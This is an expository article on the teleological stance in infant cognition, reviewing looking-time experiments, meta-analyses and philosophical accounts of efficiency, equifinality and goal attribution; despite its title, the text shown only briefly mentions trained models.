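# The teleological stance: how infants attribute goals from efficient action, and how trained models fare by the same criteria

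## The question and how infants' expectations are measured

The teleological stance is a way of making sense of an action by assuming that the movement is an efficient means to the state it ends in, given the physical constraints of the scene. The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed the idea in the 1990s to explain how babies respond to scenes like the following one.

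A one-year-old watches a small disc on a screen approach a large disc by jumping over the barrier between them. This repeats until the baby loses interest, and then the experimenters remove the barrier. The baby now looks longer if the small disc still jumps than if it moves straight across. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reported this pattern in 12-month-olds, and *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes it at nine months too. The researchers' explanation is that the baby took the purpose of the jumping to be contact with the large disc, and so expected the small disc to take the shortest route once it was open.

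The disc had no face and made no sound, so the baby had little more than the disc's path to go on. What is the least an observer needs to see before attributing a goal to something? The question also comes up with trained models, systems that get their behaviour from machine learning, because people readily describe them as trying to do things.

### Four things an observer might go by

Efficiency is one candidate. A commuter walks round a large puddle to get to the bus stop, and walks straight there when the pavement is dry. On both days she takes the most efficient route available. The puddle is a situational constraint, a feature of the surroundings that limits which actions can reach the outcome. Her detour makes sense as a way of reaching the stop only because the puddle is there.

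Equifinality means reaching the same outcome by different means when starting points or obstacles differ. For example, a cat might enter the kitchen through the door, or through the window if the door is shut. Efficiency and equifinality often occur together, but a cat that took a different roundabout route every time would show equifinality without much efficiency.

Selectivity is acting on one object while another is available. A toddler with a banana on her left and a pear on her right picks up the banana, then picks it up again after her father swaps the two fruits. Without the swap, she might simply be reaching to the left.

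Coherent preferences are the most demanding of the four. An agent has a preference when it ranks one option above another, and its preferences are coherent when they fit together and hold across contexts. For example, a diner who picks soup over salad and salad over pasta should also pick soup over pasta. Decision theory turns such requirements into axioms. A single reach for a banana can't show that an agent's preferences are coherent, but infants may not need that evidence. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) report that infants expect an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal even when they have no evidence of how it ranks the new options.

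The criteria so far all concern goal attribution, in which an observer treats an outcome as what an action is for. Observers can get this wrong. An animator laid out the small disc's path, and nobody supposes that the disc wants anything. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review by Torabian and Grossman (2023), describes "wolfpack" displays in which arrows move at random but keep pointing at a target. Viewers still see the arrows as hunting it. Whether a thing really has a goal is a separate question, which an experiment on infants cannot settle because it measures only the infants' responses.

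### Adults and moving shapes

The best-known demonstration that people see purposes in movement alone used adults. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) photographed cardboard cutouts one small shift at a time to make a film of about two and a half minutes. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The researchers showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

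Thirty-three of the women described animate beings, nearly always people (two saw birds). Nineteen told a connected story, typically about two men fighting over a woman. One viewer described what she saw almost entirely in geometric terms, but near the end she called the large triangle "he".

Heider and Simmel also ran the film backwards for another 44 women. All but two still saw human actions, but the questions already asked what kind of person each shape was, which weakens this result. Their stories varied much more than those of viewers who had seen the film forwards. The shapes and their paths were the same in both versions, which suggests that agreement between viewers depends a good deal on the order of events.

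Heider and Simmel wanted to know how their viewers' answers depended on what was on the screen, and said explicitly that they were not asking whether the answers were correct. Their film combines chases, collisions and a door, so nobody can tell from it which feature made the viewers see a purpose. The barrier scene has one agent, one obstacle and one place to get to, so the experimenter can change one thing at a time.

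### The looking-time method

Babies cannot say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event. This looking-time method is based on the assumption that babies look longer at events they did not expect.

At the start of the session, the baby sees one event repeatedly. This phase is called familiarisation if every baby gets the same number of trials, and habituation if the trials continue until the baby's looking time has fallen by a set proportion, commonly half, from its level on the first few trials. Each trial ends when the baby looks away for a set time, typically two seconds, or when a time limit runs out.

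Next the experimenter changes the situation and shows two test events, one that fits the expectation the baby has supposedly formed and one that breaks it. Half of the babies see them in the opposite order. In the detour test, as Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) describe it, the experimenter removes the obstacle, and the agent either runs straight to the target or takes the old detour. Longer looking at the old detour suggests that the baby took reaching the target to be the goal and expected the agent to get there efficiently, since the predicted result depends on both assumptions. A mere preference for new sights would lead babies to look longer at the straight run, because it is the newer of the two events.

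This doesn't rule out the possibility that babies just enjoy watching jumps or prefer what is familiar. To test these explanations, the experimenter needs a control group that sees the same test events after a first phase that gave no grounds for the expectation. With the discs, the control babies first watch the same jumps with nothing in the way. If they also look longer at the jump in the test, the barrier doesn't explain the longer looking.

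A control group of this kind should produce a null result, which is hard to interpret. Babies who look equally long at both events may have no expectation, but they may also be too tired to show one or have missed the difference between the events, or the sample may be too small to detect a small difference in looking time. A null result on its own therefore shows only that the experiment did not detect an expectation, not that babies of that age lack one. In a control group, it becomes informative alongside a clear positive result from babies of the same age who saw the same displays, but even then the fair test is whether the two groups differ from each other.

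### Is it surprise or novelty?

The main objection to the method is that infants may look longer at whatever is visually new. Any two test events must differ visibly, and infants respond to changes in colour, shape, brightness and motion. The longer looking that psychologists attribute to a violated expectation may be just another response to such changes.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested this by pooling 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged between three and twelve months. The studies concerned either objects (do babies expect an unsupported ball to fall?) or agents (do they expect efficient, goal-directed action?). From each study they took three consecutive trials: the last one of the first phase, the first expected test event and the first unexpected test event. This gave them two differences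 to compare:

perceptual novelty = looking at the expected event − looking at the last familiar event

violated expectation = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

The expected event looks new but contains no surprise, so the first difference isolates the pull of a new sight.

Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at new sights and 2.1 seconds longer at events that violated their expectations, so the two effects were about equally large. As standardised mean differences, which express a gap in units of the spread between infants, the effects were 0.239 for perceptual novelty (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.369) and 0.290 for violated expectation (0.208 to 0.372). Proportional differences fitted the data better, and by that measure infants looked about a quarter longer in each case. The violated-expectation effect was above zero in 62 of the 76 studies.

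These effects are small. The studies averaged 25 infants each, and a single experiment of that size will often miss a real effect this small, which is another reason to be cautious about null results. Publication bias may also have inflated the estimate. One of two tests for it found signs that small studies with weak results were missing, and the larger of two corrections lowered the estimate to 0.166, still clearly above zero.

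Kunin and colleagues then asked whether the same factors predict both effects, as they should if both are one process. The factors seem to differ. Perceptual novelty had a larger effect in studies that used habituation, while violated expectation had a larger effect in studies of younger infants. Individual babies who habituated faster responded more to new sights but no more to unexpected events, which Kunin and colleagues regard as their strongest evidence that the two processes are separate.

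It is probably weaker than they suggest. Habituation ends, by definition, on trials with little looking, and the last of those trials is included in the sum for perceptual novelty but not in the sum for violated expectation, so some of the difference may come from how the sums are calculated. They also point out that researchers may design simpler experiments for younger babies, which is a problem for the age result.

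The way Kunin and colleagues selected studies provides simpler and stronger evidence against the objection. They included a study only if its unexpected event was no more visually novel than its expected one. If babies simply looked longer at novel events, the second difference should have been zero or negative. It was positive, and the team found no sign that it was smaller in studies where the expected event was the more novel one. So the method does measure something besides novelty, at least on average. This average doesn't establish that any particular experiment does so, or what the violated expectation was about.

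### One dataset, seven analyses

Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023) examined that last problem in *The pupil collaboration* by having seven teams analyse the same recordings of infants. The recordings came from a version of the object-swap test, the standard test of selectivity, which the psychologist Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. In her experiment, babies watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys until they lost interest. The toys then changed places. Babies looked longer when the hand took its old path to the new toy than when it took a new path to the old toy, and Woodward concluded that they had seen the old toy as the goal.

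Sirois and colleagues object that in this design the new toy always lies at the end of the old path, so it is unclear whether the toy or the path held the babies' attention. They showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of old and new toy with old and new path. Another 32 babies began the session but became upset, did not finish or gave unusable recordings. Total looking time did not differ reliably between the four events, so the study did not replicate Woodward's result. A closer analysis of where the babies looked found that they favoured the familiar location when the hand took its familiar path, whichever toy was there.

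The seven teams analysed pupil size. Pupils widen involuntarily with mental effort, soon after whatever prompted it, so they can show when a baby reacts, which total looking time cannot. But the analyst has to choose a baseline for measuring the widening, a stretch of the film to examine and a rule for discarding bad data. The teams chose very differently, without seeing one another's results. Baselines ranged from none to two seconds, and the number of babies kept ranged from 11 to 24. Two teams examined stretches of the film that didn't overlap, one from the first second to the third and the other from the third to the ninth.

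Their findings varied accordingly. Two teams found nothing significant. Three found an overall response to whether the path was new, and only one found an overall response to whether the toy was new. Four reported, in at least part of their analysis, that the effect of the path depended on the toy. Sirois and colleagues conclude that a paper by any one of these teams might have reflected the team's choice of analysis more than the data.

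None of the teams, however, considered its results compatible with goal attribution. Their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be, because all seven teams used the same 30 babies. Several teams also thought the sample was too small, and the babies saw each test event only once, whereas Woodward had shown each of hers three times. Sirois and colleagues accept that the failure does not show that infants cannot attribute goals.

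Their suspicion about paths is harder to dismiss, and it applies to the detour test as well as the object-swap test. In both, the unexpected event repeats the old path, so a baby drawn to familiar paths would look longer at the detour test's needless jump without attributing any goal to the disc. The control group is the main defence against this reading, because its babies watched the same jump in the first phase and should also look longer at it if they are drawn to familiar paths.

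## Judging whether an action is efficient

A man who wants a jar from the top shelf might drag a chair over and climb onto it, but nobody would expect him to do that if the jar were on the table. Infants apply the same standard to the actions they watch, according to *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003). Gergely and Csibra call it the principle of rational action, which holds that actions serve to bring about goal states by the most efficient means available.

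### Three elements and one principle

The principle connects an action, a goal state and the situational constraints, none of which is a mental state. In the kitchen example, the action is climbing, the goal state is having the jar, and the constraint is the height of the shelf. Csibra and Gergely illustrate this with the chicken that crossed the road "to get to the other side", which explains the crossing by where the chicken ends up without referring to what it wants.

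Gergely states in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that an observer can treat an end state as the goal of a movement if, and only if, the movement is an efficient way to reach it under the constraints. If the movement is inefficient, the observer has no grounds for thinking it was made to reach that end state.

The observer needs a goal to judge efficiency and needs the efficiency judgement to identify a goal, which can look circular. In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003) accepts that the two judgements are inseparable. The observer has to find an end state that fits both the movement and the surroundings, much as someone doing a crossword has to find a word that fits both the clue and the letters already there.

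Under Csibra's definition, an action is goal-directed only if the agent performs it to achieve some further end. This rules out counting the movement itself as the goal. Otherwise every movement would qualify as efficient, including a disc's jump with no obstacle in its way. In practice, we can ask whether we would still expect the action if the end no longer required it.

The psychologists David and Ann Premack suggested instead that babies expect an "appropriate" change of method when an agent's surroundings change. Gergely and Csibra (1997), in an earlier paper also called *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, replied that this restates their own account less precisely. They have a point, because the Premacks' version yields no predictions until someone says what makes a change appropriate, whereas there is usually only one most efficient path.

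An observer who knows any two of the elements can work out the third. If you know that the man wants the jar and that the shelf is high, you can predict that he will use the chair. If you see him drag the chair towards a tall cupboard, you can guess that he wants something from the top of it before he gets there. If a door hides the shelf but you see him climb up and come down with the jar, you can infer that the shelf is high.

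### The detour test and its control

The detour test checks whether babies can predict the action from the other two elements. They know the small disc ends up beside the large one and can see that nothing is between them, so they should expect the straight path. The 12-month-olds in the 1995 experiment did expect it. According to Gergely, their attention did not increase at all when they saw the straight approach, although it was new to them.

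In the control version, the small disc made the same jump, but the rectangle stood behind it and blocked nothing. Babies who saw this version looked at the two test events for about the same amount of time.

The discs in this experiment behaved a little like people. As Wik (2021) describes in the review *Teleological Stance*, they swelled and shrank in turn, and the small one approached the barrier and backed away before it jumped. In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) removed these cues and tested infants aged nine and twelve months. The infants could not tell whether the ball moved by itself or something had thrown it. In the control, the ball flew the same curve over the rectangle but had room to pass underneath.

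At both ages, babies looked longer at the needlessly curved path if they had first seen the same path clear an obstacle, while control babies did not. Six-month-olds did not show the effect. Csibra and colleagues concluded that babies' early reasoning about agents starts from a principle rather than from cues.

Babies in the control group would also have shown any preference for jumps, big movements or familiar paths, so the longer looking must have something to do with how the jump related to the rectangle.

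Based on the control, the researchers also claimed that babies form no clear expectation after watching inefficient action. The disc had only jumped, so babies who assumed that agents repeat themselves would look longer at the straight path, while babies who assumed that this disc would take the shortest path would look longer at the jump. The control babies did neither. Gergely's explanation is that the disc ignored an open path, so the babies could not make sense of its jump as a means to contact and had no basis for a prediction.

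Csibra describes a similar contrast with human hands, from a 2000 experiment by Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy. The toys then switched places, and the babies looked longer when the hand touched the old box, which now held the other toy. In the control, the toys lay in front of the boxes, so the hand didn't need to open a box to get one. Those babies had no clear expectation and looked slightly longer when the hand touched the other box. This counts against the idea that babies are simply drawn to familiar paths, because they would then have looked longer at the old box in both versions.

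Imitation studies provide evidence that does not depend on looking times. In 1988, Andrew Meltzoff had an adult lean forward and switch on a light by touching it with his head. Most of the 14-month-olds who watched did the same a week later. Gergely and two colleagues repeated this in 2002 with an adult who was holding a blanket round her shoulders with both hands. Only a minority of the babies copied the head touch. Csibra interprets this as showing that the babies understood she had used her head because her hands were occupied, and that this reason did not apply to them because their own hands were free.

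### Working out what is out of view

Csibra and three colleagues tested the other two inferences in 2003. To see whether babies can infer a goal, they showed them a big ball following a small one across a screen. The small ball goes through a gap between two barriers. The big ball goes around the barriers and continues in the direction the small one went. Both balls leave the screen, so the babies never see the big one catch the small one.

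One group of 12-month-olds then saw the same chase with a wider gap. They looked longer when the big ball still went round than when it went through. Another group saw what happened beyond the edge of the original scene. The small ball stopped there, and the big ball either stopped beside it or went past and left. The babies looked longer when the big ball went past. Both results make sense if the babies took catching the small ball to be the big ball's goal.

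The second test has a weakness, since infants may just find a ball that keeps going more interesting than one that stops. Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, ran a version with 20 babies of the same age in the chasing condition. They controlled for the total amount of motion in the test events and added a condition in which the first event was not a chase. Csibra cites an early report of their work as a successful replication.

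In the hidden-constraint test, a screen covered the area that the agent jumped over. When the experimenters removed the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was no obstacle behind it, as though they had assumed that the jump had a reason. Nine-month-olds made neither inference, according to Wik. Csibra's team suggested that younger babies can recognise an efficient action when they can see all three elements but cannot yet infer a missing one.

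Infants are similarly limited in judging failed actions. Wik describes an experiment by Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman (2009), in which babies watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball and either grasp it or fall short. The barrier then disappeared. Babies of ten and twelve months looked longer at the same roundabout reach whether or not the person had succeeded earlier. Eight-month-olds did so only if they had seen her get the ball. A failed reach doesn't show the goal state, so the baby has to infer it.

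The age at which infants succeed depends a good deal on the task. Eighteen-month-olds who watch an adult fail at something will often perform the action the adult was attempting, but 12-month-olds do not. Csibra points out that copying the intended action is harder than making sense of the chase, because the baby has to replace the outcome she saw with another. The failures at eight and nine months are also null results, and infants that young might succeed with an easier display, which is roughly what happened with the detour test at six months.

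### Lowest cost, or a simpler rule about paths?

Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, noticed that the detour test and its control allow simpler explanations. Babies might know a rule of thumb that agents go straight to their goals when nothing is in the way. They might learn during the session that this particular agent is efficient. Or they might notice that it always jumps just high enough to clear the barrier. The control does not rule out learning during the session, because control babies never see the agent act efficiently and so have much less to learn from.

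Their agent was a red ball with eyes and a smile. As it headed for a blue cone, a barrier dropped in front of it, and it backed up and jumped over. In the first phase the barriers had three different heights, and the ball cleared each by the same margin. Then a much lower barrier appeared, and the ball either made a low jump that cleared it by the usual margin or repeated the highest jump from the first phase. Both paths curve over an obstacle, so a rule about straight, unobstructed paths does not favour either.

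Liu and Spelke ran this version and two variations on it, with 20 six-month-olds in each:

| What the babies saw first | Test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps over barriers | Low barrier in the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| Same jumps, barriers beyond the cone | Nothing in the way | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| Same jumps, barriers beyond the cone | Low barrier in the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

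The babies looked reliably longer at the high jump when a low barrier was in the way (p = 0.006 in the first row and 0.011 in the last). When nothing was in the way, the difference in looking time was not significant (p = 0.65).

The last row is the most informative because these babies had only seen the ball make pointless jumps, so they could not have learned that it was efficient. They still expected it to take the more efficient path the first time something blocked its way. Liu and Spelke conclude that babies have a general expectation that agents will act efficiently, which they apply to new situations.

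This changes what we can conclude from the control in the detour test, which had seemed to show that babies stop predicting an agent's actions once it has acted inefficiently. Liu and Spelke propose that babies stop only for the situation in which the agent was inefficient, and expect efficiency again when the constraints change. Wik suggests that the babies may instead have found both jumps more or less efficient, and so never stopped expecting the agent to act efficiently. That is hard to reconcile with the middle row, where babies who had seen the same jumps showed no sign of expecting the lower one. Both jumps there were unnecessary, so perhaps the babies found them equally odd.

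The difference between the first and middle rows is only narrowly significant (p = 0.042), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.081) when Liu and Spelke left out one baby with an unusually large influence on the result. They also point out that the babies may not have been thinking about effort. The high jump covered a longer and less direct path, so babies who cared only about path length would have responded in the same way.

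### How large is the effect?

Wik's review includes a meta-analysis that combines results from 15 papers, which tested 1,020 infants between 3 and 15 months old. In the 36 experimental conditions, where infants first saw an efficient action, they looked longer at the inefficient test event by d = 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation. In the 17 control conditions, the effect was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two sets of conditions, which matters more than either number alone, was reliable (p < 0.001).

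Wik's work is a student thesis from UiT The Arctic University of Norway. The supervisor, Mikołaj Hernik of Hernik and Southgate, proposed the topic and the analyses and checked the coding of the data. His involvement makes errors less likely, but it also means nobody outside this line of research had a close role.

The experimental results vary widely, from −0.42 to 2.75. Wik estimates that about 73% of the variation between conditions reflects real differences rather than chance. Some of it arises because he included conditions that researchers had designed to weaken the effect, such as failed reaches. Age also explains some of it, although the effect did not rise steadily with age. The average was 0.19 at three and a half months (not significant), 0.57 at six to seven months, 0.32 at eight to ten and 0.83 at twelve to fourteen. Much of the variation remains unexplained.

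Wik also found signs of publication bias, since smaller experiments tended to report larger effects. The largest experimental effect came from a sample of 14 babies. Among the controls, the three most extreme results in the opposite direction came from a paper with eight babies per condition. Both patterns would make the gap between the experimental and control conditions look wider than it is. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.43, though it is unlikely to be zero.

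The average for the controls can help show what babies make of an inefficient action. If they saw the control films as just moving shapes, they should prefer the straight path at test because it is new. Wik found no reliable preference for it and no change with age, which he takes as support for the view that babies try to interpret the action and then give up.

I would not lean on this too heavily.

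Wik's p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.07, which is consistent with a small preference for the new path. He also counted the last row of Liu and Spelke's table as a control because those babies had first seen an inefficient agent. But those babies did form an expectation, and excluding them would move the average slightly further towards the new path.

Newer work is broadly consistent with a modest effect. Kunin and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 for violated expectations, which is in the same range, though their average covers experiments on objects as well as agents.

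Researchers have also begun to test babies at home over video calls. Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, ran four sets of studies both in person and online, two of which measured looking time, and got comparable results. They were checking the method, so their results support online testing more than any particular claim about efficiency. They also mention an earlier online project in which babies responded as expected to violations of gravity but not to solid objects passing through each other. That could matter for an online detour test, because a detour around a barrier only seems efficient to a baby who thinks the barrier is solid.

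### When two agents work together

Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024), in *Better Together*, tested efficiency with a different kind of effort. They showed 24 babies aged 14 months an animation in which one agent chose between two routes to some food and a second agent followed. Blocks stood in the way on both routes. On one route, each agent had to push a large block three times, and on the other, a small block once. The babies looked longer when the agents took the harder route (10.3 seconds against 8.1). Because the effort depended on the number and size of the pushes, this suggests that babies this age consider more than the length of a path.

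Another 24 babies saw the same choice, except that a single large block replaced the two large ones, and the agents pushed it together. Each agent still had to push three times, so this route took as much effort as before. This time the babies looked longer when the agents took the easy route and worked separately (7.5 seconds against 6.0). They seem to have expected the agents to cooperate, even though it meant more work for the same food. The agents moved in the same way on the harder route in both studies, so a preference for watching more movement cannot explain both results.

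In a third study, both routes required cooperation, and the agents had to push three times on one and twice on the other. Vizmathy and colleagues found no evidence that babies expected the agents to take the easier route. Perhaps babies do not consider effort when agents act together, but they may also have missed the difference between three pushes and two, which is smaller than the difference between three and one.

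Vizmathy and colleagues consider two explanations for the expectation of cooperation. Babies may assume that cooperating is rewarding in itself, in which case the joint route could still be the most efficient choice. Or they may expect cooperation without weighing the effort involved. The first explanation is consistent with the principle of rational action, but it needs independent evidence that babies assume such a reward, because an observer who can add unseen rewards can make almost any effortful action look efficient.

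## Reaching one outcome by varied routes

A postman finds the front gate locked and goes round by the side path. The next day a dog is asleep on the side path, so he climbs the fence. A neighbour watching him can guess that he wants to get to the letterbox because both routes end there, without having to work out how much effort each one takes.

Equifinality means reaching the same outcome by varied routes. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, list it among the cues that might lead a baby to see an action as goal-directed. They cite Fritz Heider's 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. For Heider, equifinality helped to distinguish what people do from what merely happens. If you step out of the path of a rock rolling down a hill, it misses you, but a person trying to catch you changes direction.

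### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed a similar idea in the mid-twentieth century. They wanted to explain what makes behaviour goal-directed without supposing that a future state can cause present behaviour. They relied on two features that an observer can check. The first, plasticity, is much the same as equifinality. The second, persistence, is continued action towards the outcome, including changes in behaviour to compensate for disturbances.

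The condition for equifinality can be stated exactly. Take a range of situations, each consisting of a starting point and a set of obstacles. Behaviour is equifinal over that range if:

- the outcome is the same in every situation, and
- the means are not the same in every situation.

Behaviour is equifinal relative to a range of circumstances. The postman still delivers the mail when the gate is locked or the dog is asleep, but perhaps not when there is a flood. A wider range gives stronger evidence, and a single delivery gives none, because it can't show that the outcome would have been the same in different circumstances.

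### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl meets the same condition, though hardly anyone would say that it is trying to get to the bottom. Wherever you release it, it rolls down and settles there, and its path depends on where it started. It also shows a kind of persistence, since it rolls back if you nudge it.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives a formal treatment that shows why the marble is hard to exclude. In goal-directed behaviour, she argues, many initial states lead to one end state, so the end state alone does not reveal where the system began. She describes this as a fall in entropy, which here measures how many states the system might be in. Suppose someone releases the marble from one of eight marked points, chosen at random:

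entropy at the start = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

entropy at the end = log₂ 1 = 0 bits

Samengo argues that entropy must fall whenever behaviour is goal-directed, and conversely that an observer can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy falls. The end state can be any of a small set, as when a footballer may put the ball anywhere in the net. But the observer has to check that the starting states vary. For example, only repeated trips from different places through different traffic would show that a car was self-driving.

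The marble passes this test, and Samengo accepts equally odd cases, such as Maxwell's demon. This imaginary creature guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only to the left, until all the gas is on that side. Samengo considers "the gas wants to shrink" a rather accurate description of how the gas behaves.

The laws of physics are reversible, so the information about where the molecules started must be preserved, and it ends up in the demon's memory. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, entropy stays constant and the apparent goal disappears. With the marble, friction transfers the information about where it started to the bowl and the air as heat. Samengo concludes that whether there is an agent depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system.

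Heider knew that some physical systems are equifinal, meaning that they reach the same end from different starting points. He argued that a person's adjustments come from the person, whereas a marble in a bowl reaches the bottom because of the whole arrangement of marble, bowl and gravity. On a flat tray, the marble would stay wherever you left it, but a postman would still find the letterbox in another street.

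Nagel later offered a different solution, requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent of each other. The marble's position on the slope determines the force that pulls it back, so the marble doesn't meet this requirement. An animal's response to cold does, because the animal could in principle get cold without shivering.

Both replies exclude the marble, but neither excludes a homing missile, which steers itself. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one thinks a missile has a goal.

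Samengo's explanation is that people credit an object with a purpose only when they see no evident source of order, or when the source would be too hard to keep track of. They don't do so with the marble because the bowl is in plain view and its effect is easy to predict, so giving the marble a goal explains nothing more. The difference between the marble and the postman therefore depends partly on what the observer can see. An iron ball that a hidden magnet pulls across a table can seem to be heading for a goal until the observer sees the magnet.

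### What obstacles add

Efficiency helps here, as long as the observer can see how the thing handles obstacles. Suppose you put a small wall on the slope between the marble and the bottom of the bowl. The marble rolls into the wall and stops, although a short detour would have taken it to the bottom. Under the principle of rational action, this is a reason to deny that the bottom was its goal.

Other obstacles are less revealing. A marble that hits a thin peg may glance off and carry on down, and rainwater flows round stones by a fairly direct route. But neither can start from rest and go uphill first in order to get lower later. A good test therefore uses an obstacle that the agent can pass only by moving away from the outcome for a while, as a long wall often requires. With such a test, the efficiency criterion excludes marbles and streams, but not guided missiles.

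For infants too, equifinality suggests a goal only when the action is efficient. Biro and colleagues point out that in the 1999 flying-ball experiment, the height of the flight varied with the height of the rectangle even in the control condition. Infants in that condition still formed no clear expectation, so variation without efficiency was apparently not enough.

### A box that goes both ways

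Kamewari and colleagues (2005) showed babies aged six and a half months either a person, a humanoid robot or a moving box making a detour round an obstacle. The babies appeared to attribute a goal to the person and the robot, but not to the box. One interpretation is that young babies attribute goals only to things that look human.

*Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants* (Csibra, 2008) showed babies a box that sometimes went round the left side of an obstacle and sometimes round the right. The box in the earlier experiment had moved by itself, but it had always made its detour in the same way. Unlike the babies of the same age in that experiment, Csibra's attributed a goal to the box. He concluded that infants do not have to identify an agent by its features, and that variability is the most important behavioural cue.

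Csibra's positive result is good evidence for the first conclusion, since a box looks little like a person. The second is less secure, because the positive and negative results with boxes came from separate experiments, and the negative one was a null result. Wik also notes that infants attributed a goal to the robot even though its movements didn't vary, and suggests that they may not need variation when the agent resembles a familiar one.

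Csibra's box doesn't quite fit the philosophers' definition either. The postman changes his route because his circumstances change, but the box switched between two efficient routes while the obstacle stayed the same. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely describe this kind of variability as evidence of "freedom" or "choice", and call it the only agency cue that seems reliably linked to goal attribution.

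Requiring this sort of free variation excludes the marble, which follows the same path every time you release it from the same point. Many other things, such as a leaf in a gusty wind, still qualify unless the observer also requires a constant outcome and a reasonably efficient path. Csibra's box met both of these requirements.

Babies may even take a lack of variation as evidence that a thing has no goal. Király, Jovanovic and colleagues (2003), in *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy*, describe a 1998 experiment in which a shape kept approaching a target along the same path, although a more efficient one was open. The scene then changed so that another efficient path became available. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the shape took this better path than when it kept to its old one. They seem to have expected the shape to repeat its movement, as a mechanism would. The control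 babies in the original detour test had no such expectation.

### When the action changes something

Király and colleagues argue that a repeated outcome is not enough for attributing a goal. Their example is a dripping tap that slowly fills a sink, which nobody thinks is the goal of the drops. The drops always fall in the same way, and the researchers suspect that even a six-month-old who had never seen a tap would not credit them with a goal.

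However, the tap produces a visible change, which Király and colleagues regard as a second cue. They derive both cues from the principle of rational action. Under this principle, actions serve to bring about new states, so the observer should look for a change. Agents also choose efficient means, so they should be able to adjust their means when circumstances change.

Their experiment added a visible change to an action that had previously left babies unmoved. Amanda Woodward had found that babies of six and nine months did not seem to see a goal when a hand touched a toy with its back, an unfamiliar gesture. In the new version, the back of the hand touched the toy and then pushed it to another spot. The researchers then swapped the two toys, as in Woodward's original object-swap test. There were 16 babies in each of three age groups:

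| Age | Babies who looked longer when the hand pushed the other toy |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 of 16 |
| 8 months | 12 of 16 |
| 10 months | 14 of 16 |

The average difference in looking time was significant in the two older groups but not in the youngest. However, the effect of the event did not vary reliably with age (p = 0.296), so this does not establish that the six-month-olds were different. The six-month-olds may also have had trouble telling the toys apart, since the toys differed clearly only in shape. In an experiment by Jovanovic and colleagues, the toys also differed in colour pattern and texture, and six-month-olds did look longer when the hand pushed the other toy.

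Woodward herself suggested a simpler explanation. Only one toy had moved in the first phase, so the babies may just have been surprised to see the other one move. Király and colleagues reply by citing a further experiment by Jovanovic and colleagues, in which a mechanical claw moved a toy in the same way and six-month-olds did not respond as they had to the hand. If the toy's movement explained the result, the babies should have responded the same way to both.

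This reply is reasonable, but it raises the question of why a hand succeeds and a claw fails. Király and colleagues think babies don't need to see a hand vary its actions because they have already seen hands do things in many different ways, whereas they have no such experience with claws. A psychologist who thinks babies first attribute goals to human actions would predict the same difference, so comparing hands with claws cannot decide between the two explanations.

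Experiments in which an object's movements vary are more helpful. In one by Biro and Glanville, either a finger or a paper tube poked a toy from different angles and in slightly different places, and the toy swayed. Babies aged six, nine and twelve months responded as though both the finger and the tube had a goal.

Biro and Leslie (2007) separated the cues further, using a wooden rod that moved by itself and had a visible effect on the toy. According to Biro and colleagues, those two cues were enough for the older babies to attribute a goal to the rod, but the youngest, at about six months, did so only when it also varied its approach. The visible effect seems to help babies identify which outcome matters, while the variation suggests that the object can pursue an outcome at all.

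### Do babies have to recognise an agent first?

Several psychologists have proposed that babies first decide whether something is a person, or at least an agent, and only then consider its goals. *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (Luo and Baillargeon, 2005) contrasts two versions of this idea. In the first, babies learn about goals from people and gradually extend what they have learned to other things. In the second, babies have a specialised reasoning system that is triggered by anything with the right features. The five-month-olds in the study credited a self-propelled box with a goal, which is hard to explain under the first version.

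The object that looks most self-propelled may not be the one that looks most goal-directed. Biro and colleagues describe an experiment in which one disc changed speed and direction unpredictably while another followed it at a constant speed. The fleeing disc looks more self-propelled, but the chaser keeps adjusting its path to reach an outcome, even though it is so predictable that it could be a heat-seeking device. A baby who had to identify the agent before attributing a goal might therefore pick the wrong disc.

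Babies in the 1999 flying-ball experiment did not see what started the ball, so they could have assumed that it moved by itself. Biro and colleagues therefore showed 42 twelve-month-olds a red ball that started moving only when a yellow ball hit it. The red ball then flew over a low, medium or high obstacle, just clearing it each time, and landed beside a blue ball. Once the obstacle was gone, the babies looked longer when the red ball still flew in a curve than when it went straight (p < 0.05). They treated its landing place as a goal even though they had seen something else set it moving.

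The result challenges Heider less than it may seem to. The yellow ball came in horizontally every time, so nothing in the collision explained why the red ball flew higher over a higher obstacle. The babies could still have attributed that adjustment to the red ball, even though the push came from the yellow one. Biro and colleagues also had no control group for this version and relied on the earlier control, in which nothing hit the ball.

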